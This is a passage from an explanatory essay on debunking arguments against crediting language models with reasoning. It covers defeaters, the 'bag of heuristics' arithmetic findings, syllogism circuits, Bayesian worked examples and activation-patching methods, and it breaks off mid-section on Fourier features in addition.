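# Debunking arguments against attributing reasoning to language models

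## What it means to say that a language model reasons

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs. These models solve problems in mathematics, logic and programming that take people careful thought, so many users and researchers say that the models reason. Some of those who disagree offer a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining what produced it, or what produced the evidence for it, without directly showing that the belief is false. They look inside a model, find that its correct answers to certain problems come from many simple rules, and conclude that those answers were never a sign of reasoning, or even that the model does not reason at all. In this dispute, attributing reasoning to a model means claiming that it gets from a problem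 to its answer by inference, though people also disagree about what inference requires.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic task as learning a probability for every possible next token given the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. In the main stage of training, an optimisation program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another, to reduce the error. The training text often runs to trillions of words. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

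A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and predicts the next token. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates these numbers with information from other tokens in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" can come to reflect its link with "class". The network then outputs probabilities for the next token, a program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text.

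Some sceptics conclude that language models do not reason because they only predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that some instances of next-token prediction are themselves reasoning problems. For example, predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" completes a syllogism. A model might find that word by inference or because the sentence appears in many logic textbooks, and the training objective does not specify which.

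It also matters whether a model answers at once or after writing intermediate steps. If it immediately answers a request for the sum of 48 and 33, it does any arithmetic within the one or two forward passes that produce the answer. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations the model can do in sequence. If the model first writes intermediate steps, known as a "chain of thought", each token becomes input to all later passes and can carry a partial result forward. Millière and Buckner note that this lets a model solve inherently serial problems that no single forward pass can solve. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained so-called reasoning models to write such steps before they answer. Much of the evidence about simple rules inside models comes from immediate answers, while the most impressive results come from models that write at length first.

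### Why people credit models with reasoning

People usually attribute reasoning to a language model because it correctly answers problems that they think take reasoning. Researchers collect such problems into benchmarks and count the correct answers. Millière and Buckner's survey cites strong results on competition mathematics, logic puzzles, analogies and questions about what other people believe. OpenAI (2026) made a similar argument in May, when it announced that one of its models had settled an open problem in geometry. The company took the proof to demonstrate how deeply its systems reason, because a long argument works only if the reasoning holds together throughout.

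Teachers make the same inference about pupils, and it can go wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has mastered the operations, but then learns that the student scores no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Perhaps the tutor has been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a task, from competence, which is the underlying ability, and treat performance as fallible evidence of competence. Poor performance can also be misleading. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens ("str", "aw", "berry") with no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare that mistake to a failure of perception.

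They think it is reasonable by default to attribute mental capacities to a system that appears to have a mind, until someone gives a reason to stop. A debunking argument is an attempt to give such a reason.

### Four ways of getting a sum right

At least four processes can give 81 as the sum of 48 and 33. One is the general algorithm children learn at school: they add 8 and 3 to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8. The same steps work for any two whole numbers.

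Someone could also have memorised the answer. A table that pairs "48 + 33" with "81" gives the right result instantly, but it doesn't give the result of 48 + 34 unless it has a row for that too.

A heuristic is a simple rule that favours certain answers based on a pattern in the input and is often, but not always, right. One example is that a number ending in 8 plus a number ending in 3 ends in 1. Another is that if two numbers rounded to the nearest ten add up to 80, their sum is about 80. Neither rule alone gives the sum, but together they favour 81, the number nearest to 80 that ends in 1.

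A shortcut is a heuristic that relies on a feature found alongside the right answer in familiar cases, but that has no bearing on why the answer is right. For example, if the correct answer on a multiple-choice arithmetic worksheet is always the third option, a pupil who notices this can answer correctly without looking at the sums.

People easily confuse heuristics with shortcuts. An article carried by the National Education Policy Center, on the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's view that models may develop "bags of heuristics", defines "heuristic" as "a fancy word for a problem-solving shortcut". That is fair if "shortcut" just means a quick method. But a rule that uses the final digits of 48 and 33 draws on part of the reason the total is 81, while a rule that uses the position of a box on a worksheet does not. Researchers who traced arithmetic inside language models found rules much more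 like the first kind, based on digits and rough size, so the distinction matters a good deal for interpreting their findings.

All four processes give the same answer to 48 + 33, so the answer doesn't show which one was used. Their answers to 44 + 34 can differ. The school method gives 78. The table gives no answer if it lacks a row for this sum. The rounding rule gives about 70 and the digit rule gives a final 8, so together they produce 68, the closest number to 70 that ends in 8, which is wrong. The pupil with the worksheet gets the right answer if the worksheet's maker kept to the habit.

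The heuristics give the correct answer for every pair of two-digit numbers if the rounding rule uses the nearest five instead of the nearest ten. Its estimate is then never more than four away from the true total, and numbers with the right final digit are ten apart, so the nearest one is always the true total. For 44 + 34, the estimate is 80, and the nearest number ending in 8 is 78. Nothing in the process looks like carrying. So knowing that an answer came from a combination of rough rules isn't enough to know how reliable the combination is, or whether it tracks what makes the answer correct.

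### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock observed that most reasons support their conclusions without guaranteeing them, and that later information can cancel the support. He called such information a defeater. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) distinguishes two kinds, using the example of an object that looks red. If the object is a wall, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is red. Suppose someone then learns that red lamps are shining on the wall, and that red light can make things look red when they are not. It is no longer reasonable to infer the wall's colour from how it looks, but the lamps are no reason to think that it is some other colour, since a red wall looks red under red light too. Pollock calls this discovery an undercutting defeater because it undermines the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. A rebutting defeater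 is a reason to deny the conclusion itself, such as finding a tin labelled as the wall's paint and seeing that the paint is white.

A single case can involve both rebutting and undercutting. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock describes someone who has seen many white swans and infers that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells this person that some swans are not white, which rebuts the inference. Then Simon, whom the person trusts, reports that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony without showing that it is false, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right by accident. The original inference then stands again. A defeater can thus itself be defeated, and on Pollock's account a conclusion also survives if at least one argument for it remains undefeated.

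If a tutor learns only that the test questions had leaked, a student's good marks stop being evidence of skill, but the student may still be skilled. Chance-level scores on fresh sums would be evidence that the student lacks the skill. An argument that explains a model's right answers by heuristics or shortcuts is, on its face, like the news of the leak. It needs further support before it becomes a reason to think that the model does not reason.

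### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026, when a science journalist interviewed several researchers for the Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, they disagreed widely about what it means for a language model to reason. A result that OpenAI announced that May had sharpened the question. It concerned a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Rescaled square grids give only slightly more than *n* pairs, and for decades most mathematicians believed that nothing could do much better. For infinitely many values of *n*, the OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. External mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose,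 without special training for mathematics.

The model could not have memorised that proof, because it was not in the literature, and it is hard to see what shortcut would produce a long argument that passes expert checking. A general capacity for inference would explain the proof, but an enormous stock of heuristics for combining known techniques might too, and the finished proof would look the same either way.

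Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, leans towards the latter kind of explanation. He does not dispute the results ("We are in wondrous times", he told Quanta Magazine). His working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the steps a model writes are like the mumbling people do to jog their memory. They make the model more likely to produce the right sort of text next, and their meaning hardly matters. Mathematics and programming suit such a system because a checker can confirm each result. Training can therefore reward steps that lead to correct results without the model acquiring a general method.

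Some experiments support his view. In 2025 his laboratory replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that strings of dots could substitute for a readable chain of thought. A team from Northeastern University and Berkeley estimated that between 30% and 60% of the steps that several open models wrote had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. These findings are evidence against reading a chain of thought as a transcript of the model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the model does not reason, since reasoning could take place in the forward passes without appearing in the text. The dots, which mean nothing, presumably helped by letting the network do more computation before it answered.

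Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, holds that such models do reason, and "like a human would". He pointed to the published chain of thought behind the geometry proof, though OpenAI released only a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple, reported the best-known negative result, that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Bubeck called this wrong and blamed a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have. He has an employer's product to defend, but his objection is fair to raise. Every researcher in the essay granted that findings on small open models may not hold for the newest commercial ones.

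Mitchell, at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that training models to write out steps improves their answers, but she worries that the models may be right for the wrong reasons. In one of her studies, models did very well on visual puzzles by relying on surface-level shortcuts. She thinks how much this matters depends on the use. Biologists benefit from AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, without knowing how it makes its predictions. But when nobody can easily check an answer, people have to decide whether to trust it based on how the system reached it.

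Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not". This makes the disagreement about something an experiment can measure. By that standard, the repaired pair of heuristics in the arithmetic example would count the same as the school method.

The camps still disagree despite newer evidence. According to the commentator's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, a publicly available OpenAI model produced a proof of another conjecture, about fifty years old, on 10 July, and more such proofs followed that month. Mitchell had not changed her position by August, when she argued in the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

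Kambhampati's comparison with jogging one's memory gained some support in September. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall a third of them without extra reasoning. When they thought for longer, the models recovered up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly. Written steps can evidently help models retrieve facts. But recalling a fact requires no inference, so the study cannot show that the steps only help with retrieval when a problem does require inference.

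An experiment from October came closer to separating recall of a stored solution from the ability to work one out. The Russian technology site iXBT described it in *ИИ не смог заново открыть почти половину базовых алгоритмов информатики* (2026) ("AI could not rediscover almost half of the basic algorithms of computer science"). Researchers retrained three open models to suppress their knowledge of a particular algorithm, such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. They then set programming problems that called for that algorithm and let the models write, run and correct code. Without hints, all three models failed to recover 9 of the 20 algorithms, while each of the other 11 was recovered by at least one model. Retraining of this kind may leave traces of the old knowledge, so the researchers treat their figures as an approximate upper limit on what the models can rediscover.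 In a separate test without retraining, blocking the tokens associated with an algorithm's name cut the success rate by 19–39%, which suggests that the models had been using the name to retrieve a solution they already had.

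## The argument set out premise by premise

Knowing how a model produced an answer does not settle whether it reasoned. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how four open models complete simple sums such as "226 – 68 =". They concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers but a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each raise the probability of certain answers. But they also describe these rules as the way the models do "arithmetic reasoning", and they do not conclude that the models fail to reason. Anyone who draws that conclusion from their finding has to add premises. In full, the argument runs like this:

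1. Evidence premise: the reason for crediting the model with reasoning is that it answers certain problems correctly.
2. Mechanism premise: heuristics or shortcuts produce those correct answers.
3. Displacement premise: an answer that such mechanisms produce does not come from reasoning.
4. Scope premise: what holds on the tasks examined holds for the model in general.
5. Modest conclusion, from 1, 2 and 3: the correct answers are no reason to think that the model reasons.
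6. Strong conclusion, from 2, 3 and 4: the model does not reason.

The modest conclusion follows because answers that did not come from reasoning are not signs of it. This matters because, according to the evidence premise, the belief that the model reasons depends on those answers. Korman and Locke (2021) describe Nysha, who gets a belief about Namibia from a book and should give it up when she learns that the author was making things up. If she had also lived in Namibia for a year, the news about the book would hardly matter. Similarly, someone who had looked inside a model and watched it work through a problem step by step would have little reason to stop believing that it reasons on learning that its test scores were poor evidence.

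The strong conclusion depends on the scope premise but not on the evidence premise, because people's reasons for thinking that a model reasons have no bearing on whether it does. To see why it depends on the scope premise, suppose that a model adds two-digit numbers with a rounding rule and a digit rule, and that this is not reasoning. The model might still complete syllogisms by inference, just as a person who knows the times tables by heart can still work out who the murderer is in a detective novel.

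The displacement premise is stronger than the modest conclusion requires. The conclusion needs only the weaker claim that a model could have the same heuristics and give the same answers without reasoning. Similarly, in the case of the leaked test questions, the tutor needs to know only that a student with no skill could have earned the marks. But someone who thinks that a well-coordinated set of heuristics is one way of reasoning will deny even the weaker claim about the model.

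### From mechanism to "not reasoning" in published work

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) come closest to making the whole argument explicitly, in a case study in *Position* whose heading includes the word "debunking". They discuss base models, which are trained to predict the next token but not to follow instructions. Their argument uses two circuits (subsets of a model's components) that other researchers had already identified.

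One of these circuits completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". It identifies the names, suppresses the one that occurs twice and outputs the other, "Mary". The other circuit, an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, so if "Harry Potter" has appeared once, it predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry".

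Chan and his co-authors ask what a model with only these two circuits would do with "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The model outputs "Sam", the name that occurs only once, and then copies the words that followed "Sam" before. This gives "Sam made dinner", which is the valid conclusion. The same steps give valid conclusions for certain arguments with "either … or", "and" and "if and only if". But if the second sentence is "Sam made dinner", the name that occurs only once is "Ann", and the model concludes that Ann had lunch, which doesn't follow because Sam might have made dinner anyway.

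They then tested 13 open base models on 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 of the invalid form. Most models usually gave the completion that the two circuits would give, whether or not it was valid. The exceptions tended to make errors such as "Ann had dinner", which mixes words from the two halves of the sentence and also looks more like copying than inference.

The experiment is consistent with the mechanism premise but does not establish it, because Chan and his colleagues examined the models' outputs without checking whether these two circuits produced them. A model that interpreted "if" as "if and only if" and then reasoned correctly would also accept both forms, because both are valid on that interpretation.

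They support the displacement premise better, at least in this case. They argue that valid conclusions from such a model are "merely a coincidental byproduct", because the same steps lead just as readily to invalid ones. They assume, without saying so, that a process that ignores validity is not inference, which is plausible. Whether a name occurs twice has no bearing on what follows from a conditional, so the rule is a shortcut. But it is much harder to make the same case against a rounding rule and a final-digit rule that together always find the correct sum.

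Chan and colleagues draw only the modest conclusion. They set aside the debate over whether models can genuinely reason, and they reject the scope premise because they think it unwarranted to assume that a model keeps the same mechanisms after it learns to follow instructions. They also apply the argument to errors as well as valid completions. A base model may continue an exam question with a wrong answer because textbooks sometimes print wrong answers to explain them. Such an error does not show that the model reasons badly, any more than a valid completion shows that it reasons well.

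The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), by Pan, Liang and colleagues, contains a blunter version of the argument. It covers research on questions that take several steps, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" A model can go from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris, or it can skip France because "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" so often occur together in text. The survey describes a study in which models represented the intermediate item internally when they went through it but not when they skipped it. When the researchers removed such shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. According to the survey, this reveals that "much of the perceived reasoning capability is illusory".

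That sentence is about perceived capability, so it presupposes the evidence premise, and the study supplies the mechanism premise. The displacement premise appears earlier, in the definition of shortcuts as correlations or "surface-level heuristics" that "mimic reasoning without performing the underlying computation". The premise is easy to accept in the Eiffel Tower example, since nothing in the model corresponds to the step through France. But a reader could also count the rule about final digits as a surface-level heuristic. The definition would then rule it out as reasoning before anyone had asked whether a combination of such rules performs the computation in its own way.

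The word "much" limits the conclusion, and Pan and colleagues do not accept an unrestricted scope premise either. They describe a small model that learned to find paths through tree diagrams by working backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree in each layer of the model, and they count this as structured reasoning.

Some debunking arguments omit the mechanism premise. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models a code in which words stood for digits and operators, followed by a sum written in that code. With one choice of words, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 always recognised the sum, but the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek r1 sometimes answered the question about France or became confused. De Leeuw and colleagues hold that the results undermine the "widespread and pernicious tendency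 to attribute reasoning abilities to LLMs".

De Leeuw and colleagues infer from these errors that the models rely on associations between words. But the mechanism premise is about correct answers, and explaining how misleading words throw a model off doesn't explain how it adds the numbers when they don't. Their argument belongs with what Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy, which starts from failures on variations of a task. It also relies heavily on the scope premise, because they use results from four models on five additions to suggest how models might fail in decisions that call for symbolic reasoning. OpenAI released two of the four models in late 2024.

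The displacement premise is most visible in philosophy. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) discuss abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis that would explain some facts, such as overnight rain from a wet lawn. When a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil and then settle on the battery. Floridi and his co-authors hold that it does this from "learned associations rather than performing abductive inferences". By writing "rather than", they assume that a process cannot do both.

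They also consider the objection that models beat people on some reasoning tests. They reply that a model may have seen many similar examples and may combine the various approaches in its training data, which can make it unexpectedly robust, as a stack of paper is harder to tear than a single sheet. They argue that this is still not understanding, mainly because a model may fail when a puzzle takes an unfamiliar form. That is a reason to doubt how far the combination generalises, but it doesn't explain why a combination that did generalise would still fall short of inference.

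*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more cautious argument, about understanding rather than reasoning. It describes a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that behaves more like a committee than a single mind. It acknowledges the possible objection that relying on heuristics does not in itself rule out understanding, but replies that people can override their heuristics and look for simpler, unifying explanations. It adds that even broad success does not reveal whether a model has principled mechanisms or "merely a swarm of shallow heuristics". This last point requires only that the two kinds of model could perform equally well, not the full displacement premise.

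### Training or mechanism, superfluous or excluded

These arguments differ in the facts they appeal to and in what they infer from them. Grzankowski and colleagues use both differences to sort what they call etiological debunking arguments, which are arguments from causal history. The causal history may be that of the model, meaning how developers trained it, or that of a particular output, meaning the mechanism that generated it. From either, a debunker may conclude that a mental explanation is superfluous because something else already explains the behaviour. Alternatively, the debunker may conclude that the mental explanation is excluded because the model lacks something that the mental state requires. Their examples of the four combinations are as follows:

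| | Mental explanation is superfluous | Mental explanation is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to training | A model's reports of conscious experience are no evidence of consciousness, because training on text full of such reports explains them. | Coherent text is no evidence that a model understands language, because understanding comes only from communicating with other speakers, which the model has never done. |
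| Appeal to mechanism | A model's apparent assertions are no evidence that it has beliefs, because next-token prediction explains them. | A model that avoids "pain" in a game gives no evidence of feeling pain, because pain takes a body and the model only multiplies matrices. |

Grzankowski and his co-authors present these as examples of how people argue, and they are sceptical of most such arguments. A superfluity argument, for instance, succeeds only if the mental and non-mental explanations compete and the non-mental one is better.

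The heuristics argument belongs in the bottom row because it appeals to how a model produces particular answers. Its column depends on the version of the argument. On one version, heuristics already account for the correct answers, so there is no need to suppose that the model also reasons. This is a superfluity argument, which on its own leads only to the modest conclusion. On the other version, an answer from heuristics is the wrong kind of thing to be a product of reasoning. This is an exclusion argument, which uses the displacement premise at full strength and, together with the scope premise, leads to the strong conclusion.

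Writers easily slide from one version to the other, because "we need not suppose that the model reasons" and "the model cannot have been reasoning" can both be summarized as "the model isn't really reasoning". Chan and colleagues mostly keep to the superfluity version. They argue that two circuits suffice for the valid conclusions, and they point out that base models are trained to produce likely text, not correct answers. Floridi and colleagues are closer to the exclusion version, since they list things that a reasoner has and a model supposedly lacks, such as explicit representations of truth and causality.

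The heuristics argument also has an advantage over the others in the bottom row, because specific heuristics help predict when a model will be right. The rules that round to the nearest ten and match the final digit, for instance, predict a particular wrong answer to 44 + 34, and an experimenter can check whether a model gives it. "It only multiplies matrices" and "it only predicts the next token" don't help with such predictions, because they are true of a model whatever it outputs.

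### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a discovery about heuristics should change someone's confidence that a model reasons. Let R be the hypothesis that the model reasons and H the hypothesis that it contains heuristics sufficient for success on some test. Each starts with a probability of 0.5. If either is true, the model will certainly succeed on the test. If neither is true, it succeeds by luck with a probability of 0.05. An observer sees the model succeed (S) and later learns that H is true.

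The starting probabilities do not fix how R and H are related. The heuristics and the reasoning might be independent, so that learning about one says nothing about the other. Heuristics might count against reasoning, with P(R|H), the probability of R given H, at 0.1 and P(R|not-H) at 0.9. Or they might count in its favour, with those two values reversed. In every version the overall probability of R is 0.5, but the four combinations of R and H receive different shares of the total:

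| | Independent | Heuristics count against reasoning | Heuristics count in favour of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and H | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| R without H | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| H without R | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| P(S) | 0.7625 | 0.9525 | 0.5725 |
| P(R\|S), after seeing success | 0.656 | 0.525 | 0.873 |
| P(R\|S, H), after also learning H | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

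For example, in the middle column H has a probability of 0.5 and R has a probability of 0.1 given H, so both are true with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The model fails only if neither hypothesis is true and it has no luck. The probability of success is therefore 1 − 0.95 × P(neither), which in the independent version is 1 − 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.7625. Because R guarantees success, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives P(R|S) = 0.5 / P(S), or about 0.656 in the independent version.

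Once the observer learns H, success was certain whether or not the model reasons, so it cannot help to tell the two possibilities apart:

P(R|S, H) = P(S|R, H) × P(R|H) / P(S|H) = 1 × P(R|H) / 1 = P(R|H)

The final credence, or degree of confidence, is therefore always P(R|H), however impressive the success seemed beforehand, but credence can fall or rise to reach that value. In the independent version, it rises from 0.5 to 0.656 and then falls back to exactly 0.5. This is pure undercutting, and the observer has no more reason to deny that the model reasons than before the test. If heuristics count against reasoning, credence falls from 0.525 to 0.1. Losing the evidence from success can only return it to 0.5, and the rest of the fall comes from H, which acts here as a rebutting defeater. If heuristics count in favour of reasoning, credence rises from 0.873 to 0.9. This could happen if combining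 heuristics is how such a model reasons, or if the training that produces one usually produces the other.

So the same discovery about the inside of a model can lower confidence that it reasons, raise it slightly or return it to its starting point. The experiment that establishes H doesn't determine which, because the effect depends on how heuristics bear on reasoning, the question the displacement premise answers. Someone who accepts that premise will set P(R|H) low, provided they also think the tested tasks are representative of the model's behaviour, while someone who thinks networks reason by combining heuristics will set it high. Neither can settle the disagreement by appealing to the model's successes, because both accept that the heuristics would have produced them.

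All this assumes that the heuristics guarantee success. Suppose instead that R and H are independent but that heuristics alone succeed only 80% of the time. After seeing one success and learning H, the observer's credence in R is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.56, so a little support for R remains. Now suppose the model solves ten problems in a row. If heuristics alone would solve each with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, they would solve all ten only about 11% of the time. Credence in R is then about 0.9, even though the observer knows about the heuristics. The philosopher Matthew McGrath counts a partial loss of support as defeat, as well as a complete loss. By that standard, the heuristics still defeat some of the support for R, but not much.

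A debunker therefore has to show that heuristics are enough to produce the successes that impressed people, not just that the model contains some heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues come close to showing this for one kind of task. In the model they examined most closely, the circuit in which they found the heuristics accounts for 96% of performance on two-number sums where every number is small enough to be a single token. They suggest that the finding could apply to other reasoning tasks, but we can't infer from that figure how often the same kind of rule would get a model through a proof with hundreds of steps.

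## What has been found inside the models

The mechanism premise holds that heuristics or shortcuts produce a model's correct answers. Supporting it requires evidence from inside the network, and the most detailed evidence concerns arithmetic with two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues traced problems such as "226 – 68 =" through four open models, concentrating on Meta's Llama3-8B. That model correctly completed 95% of their additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, which used numbers up to 300.

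### Finding the components behind an answer

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position in the text to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation. The higher the activation, the more strongly the neuron adds its fixed pattern to the list of numbers that the model keeps for that position.

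To find out which components matter for a sum, the researchers used activation patching, which means transplanting part of one computation into another. They ran the model on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored what every component produced. Then they ran it on "226 – 68 =" and replaced the output of a single component with the stored one. Swapping a component that plays no part in the calculation leaves the answer at 158. Swapping one that carries information about the numbers makes 158 less probable, and may make 38, the answer to the other sum, more probable. They measured the effect as

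E = ½ × [(P′(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) / P′(158)]

where P is a probability before the swap and P′ is the same probability after it. For example, if a swap cut the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raised that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05, E would be ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5.

The researchers did this for every MLP and attention head at every position, and averaged the results over many sums. Few attention heads had much effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, one head copies information about the first number to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. Other heads do the same for the operator and the second number. MLPs in the upper half of the network then do most of the computation at that position. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to guess the answer from the network's internal numbers. Consistent with the first test, these succeeded only at the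 final position and only from layer 16 onwards.

The components that matter make up the circuit. To check that it is enough by itself, the researchers replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average output over all the sums, which removes any information about the particular sum. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(model) − NL(nothing))

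NL is the network's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any token. NL(model) is always 1 because the researchers used only arithmetic problems that the model gets right. NL(nothing) is NL when every component is set to its average. If NL(nothing) were 0.5 and NL(circuit) were 0.98, faithfulness would be (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96. The measured faithfulness also averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

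This 96% compares scores and is not an accuracy rate. Whenever NL(circuit) is below 1 for a sum, some other token has the highest score, so the circuit alone would get that sum wrong, perhaps narrowly. A faithfulness of 0.96 shows that the circuit supplies nearly all the support for the right answer, but not how often the circuit alone would give that answer.

### From neurons to rules

The researchers next patched individual neurons in the MLPs of the upper 16 layers. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness when the others were held at their average activations. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it.

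For each of these neurons, the researchers plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed patterns that a person can put into words. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 – 68, and it raises the scores of numbers in that interval. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and supply information that later layers use. By looking at the plots, the researchers identified five types of rule:

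- Range rules apply when one of the numbers, or the result, falls in a certain interval.
- Remainder rules apply when a number or the result leaves a certain remainder on division, for example when the result is a multiple of 8.
- Digit-pattern rules apply when certain digits stand in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens place.
- Equal-number rules apply when the two numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons raise the score of 0.
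- Multi-result rules, which the researchers defined only for division, raise the scores of a few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7.

A program then compared every neuron with every candidate rule. A neuron matched a rule if the rule covered about 60% or more of the sums for which the neuron was most active or contributed most to the answer. Of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the rest.

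None of these rules alone picks out 158. The answer comes from many small boosts that add up, which a simplified tally with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that four rules apply to 226 – 68 and that each adds 1 to the score of every number that fits it:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Has 5 in the tens place | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
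| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No other number fits all four rules, so 158 gets the highest score. The network converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so a number that scores 1 point higher than another is e (about 2.7) times as probable. If four neurons followed each rule instead of one, 158 would score 4 points higher than 168 and be about 55 times as probable.

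Some of the rules in the tally overlap. Without the rule about even numbers, 158 still wins, because every number that ends in 8 is even. Without the rule about the tens place, it ties with 168 and 178.

### Switching the rules off

To test whether the rules cause the right answers, Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In one, they took a single rule, such as "the first number is even", and set the activation of every neuron that followed that rule to zero. The model's accuracy, which averaged 95% beforehand, fell by 29% on average, and it fell further on sums covered by the rule than on other sums. According to the researchers, accuracy did not collapse completely because some neurons are inactive for sums that their rule should cover, and because each sum falls under several rules, so the others still support the right answer.

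In the other experiment, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to a given sum and switched off the neurons that best fitted those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that did not apply. This is the more impressive result because the researchers could identify the neurons a sum depended on from just the two numbers and the answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, and the same happened in versions saved earlier in training. The model had evidently relied mainly on these rules since at least the earliest version examined, which was already good at arithmetic.

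To find the cause of the model's errors, they also compared 50 sums that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. They had suspected that too few rules applied to the sums it got wrong, but on average more neurons had rules that covered those sums. On the sums it got wrong, the neurons contributed slightly less in total to the score of the correct answer, but the difference was small and explains the errors only in part.

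Nikankin and colleagues place their bag of heuristics somewhere between memorised answers and a general algorithm. A rule about results between 150 and 180 covers thousands of sums, so it isn't a memorised answer. A general algorithm would in theory work on every sum, but the models fail on some ordinary ones.

The study has limits, some of which the researchers point out. Every number was a single token, which in Llama3-8B is possible up to 1,000. The school method works digit by digit, so a model that receives one token per digit might add differently. The models answered without written working. The researchers chose the rule types themselves, so the matches partly reflect which patterns people find easy to recognise. Two of the four models were also poor at the arithmetic. GPT-J got 37% right and Pythia-6.9B 43%, and division problems, half of which have the answer 0, raised both averages.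 In those two models, the rules explain a minority of the answers, and little success that anyone would have taken for reasoning. Newer models may add differently.

### Waves, clocks and final digits

Other researchers who studied addition described finding a method rather than a collection of rules. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then studied how each component changes the scores of possible answers. For "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8.

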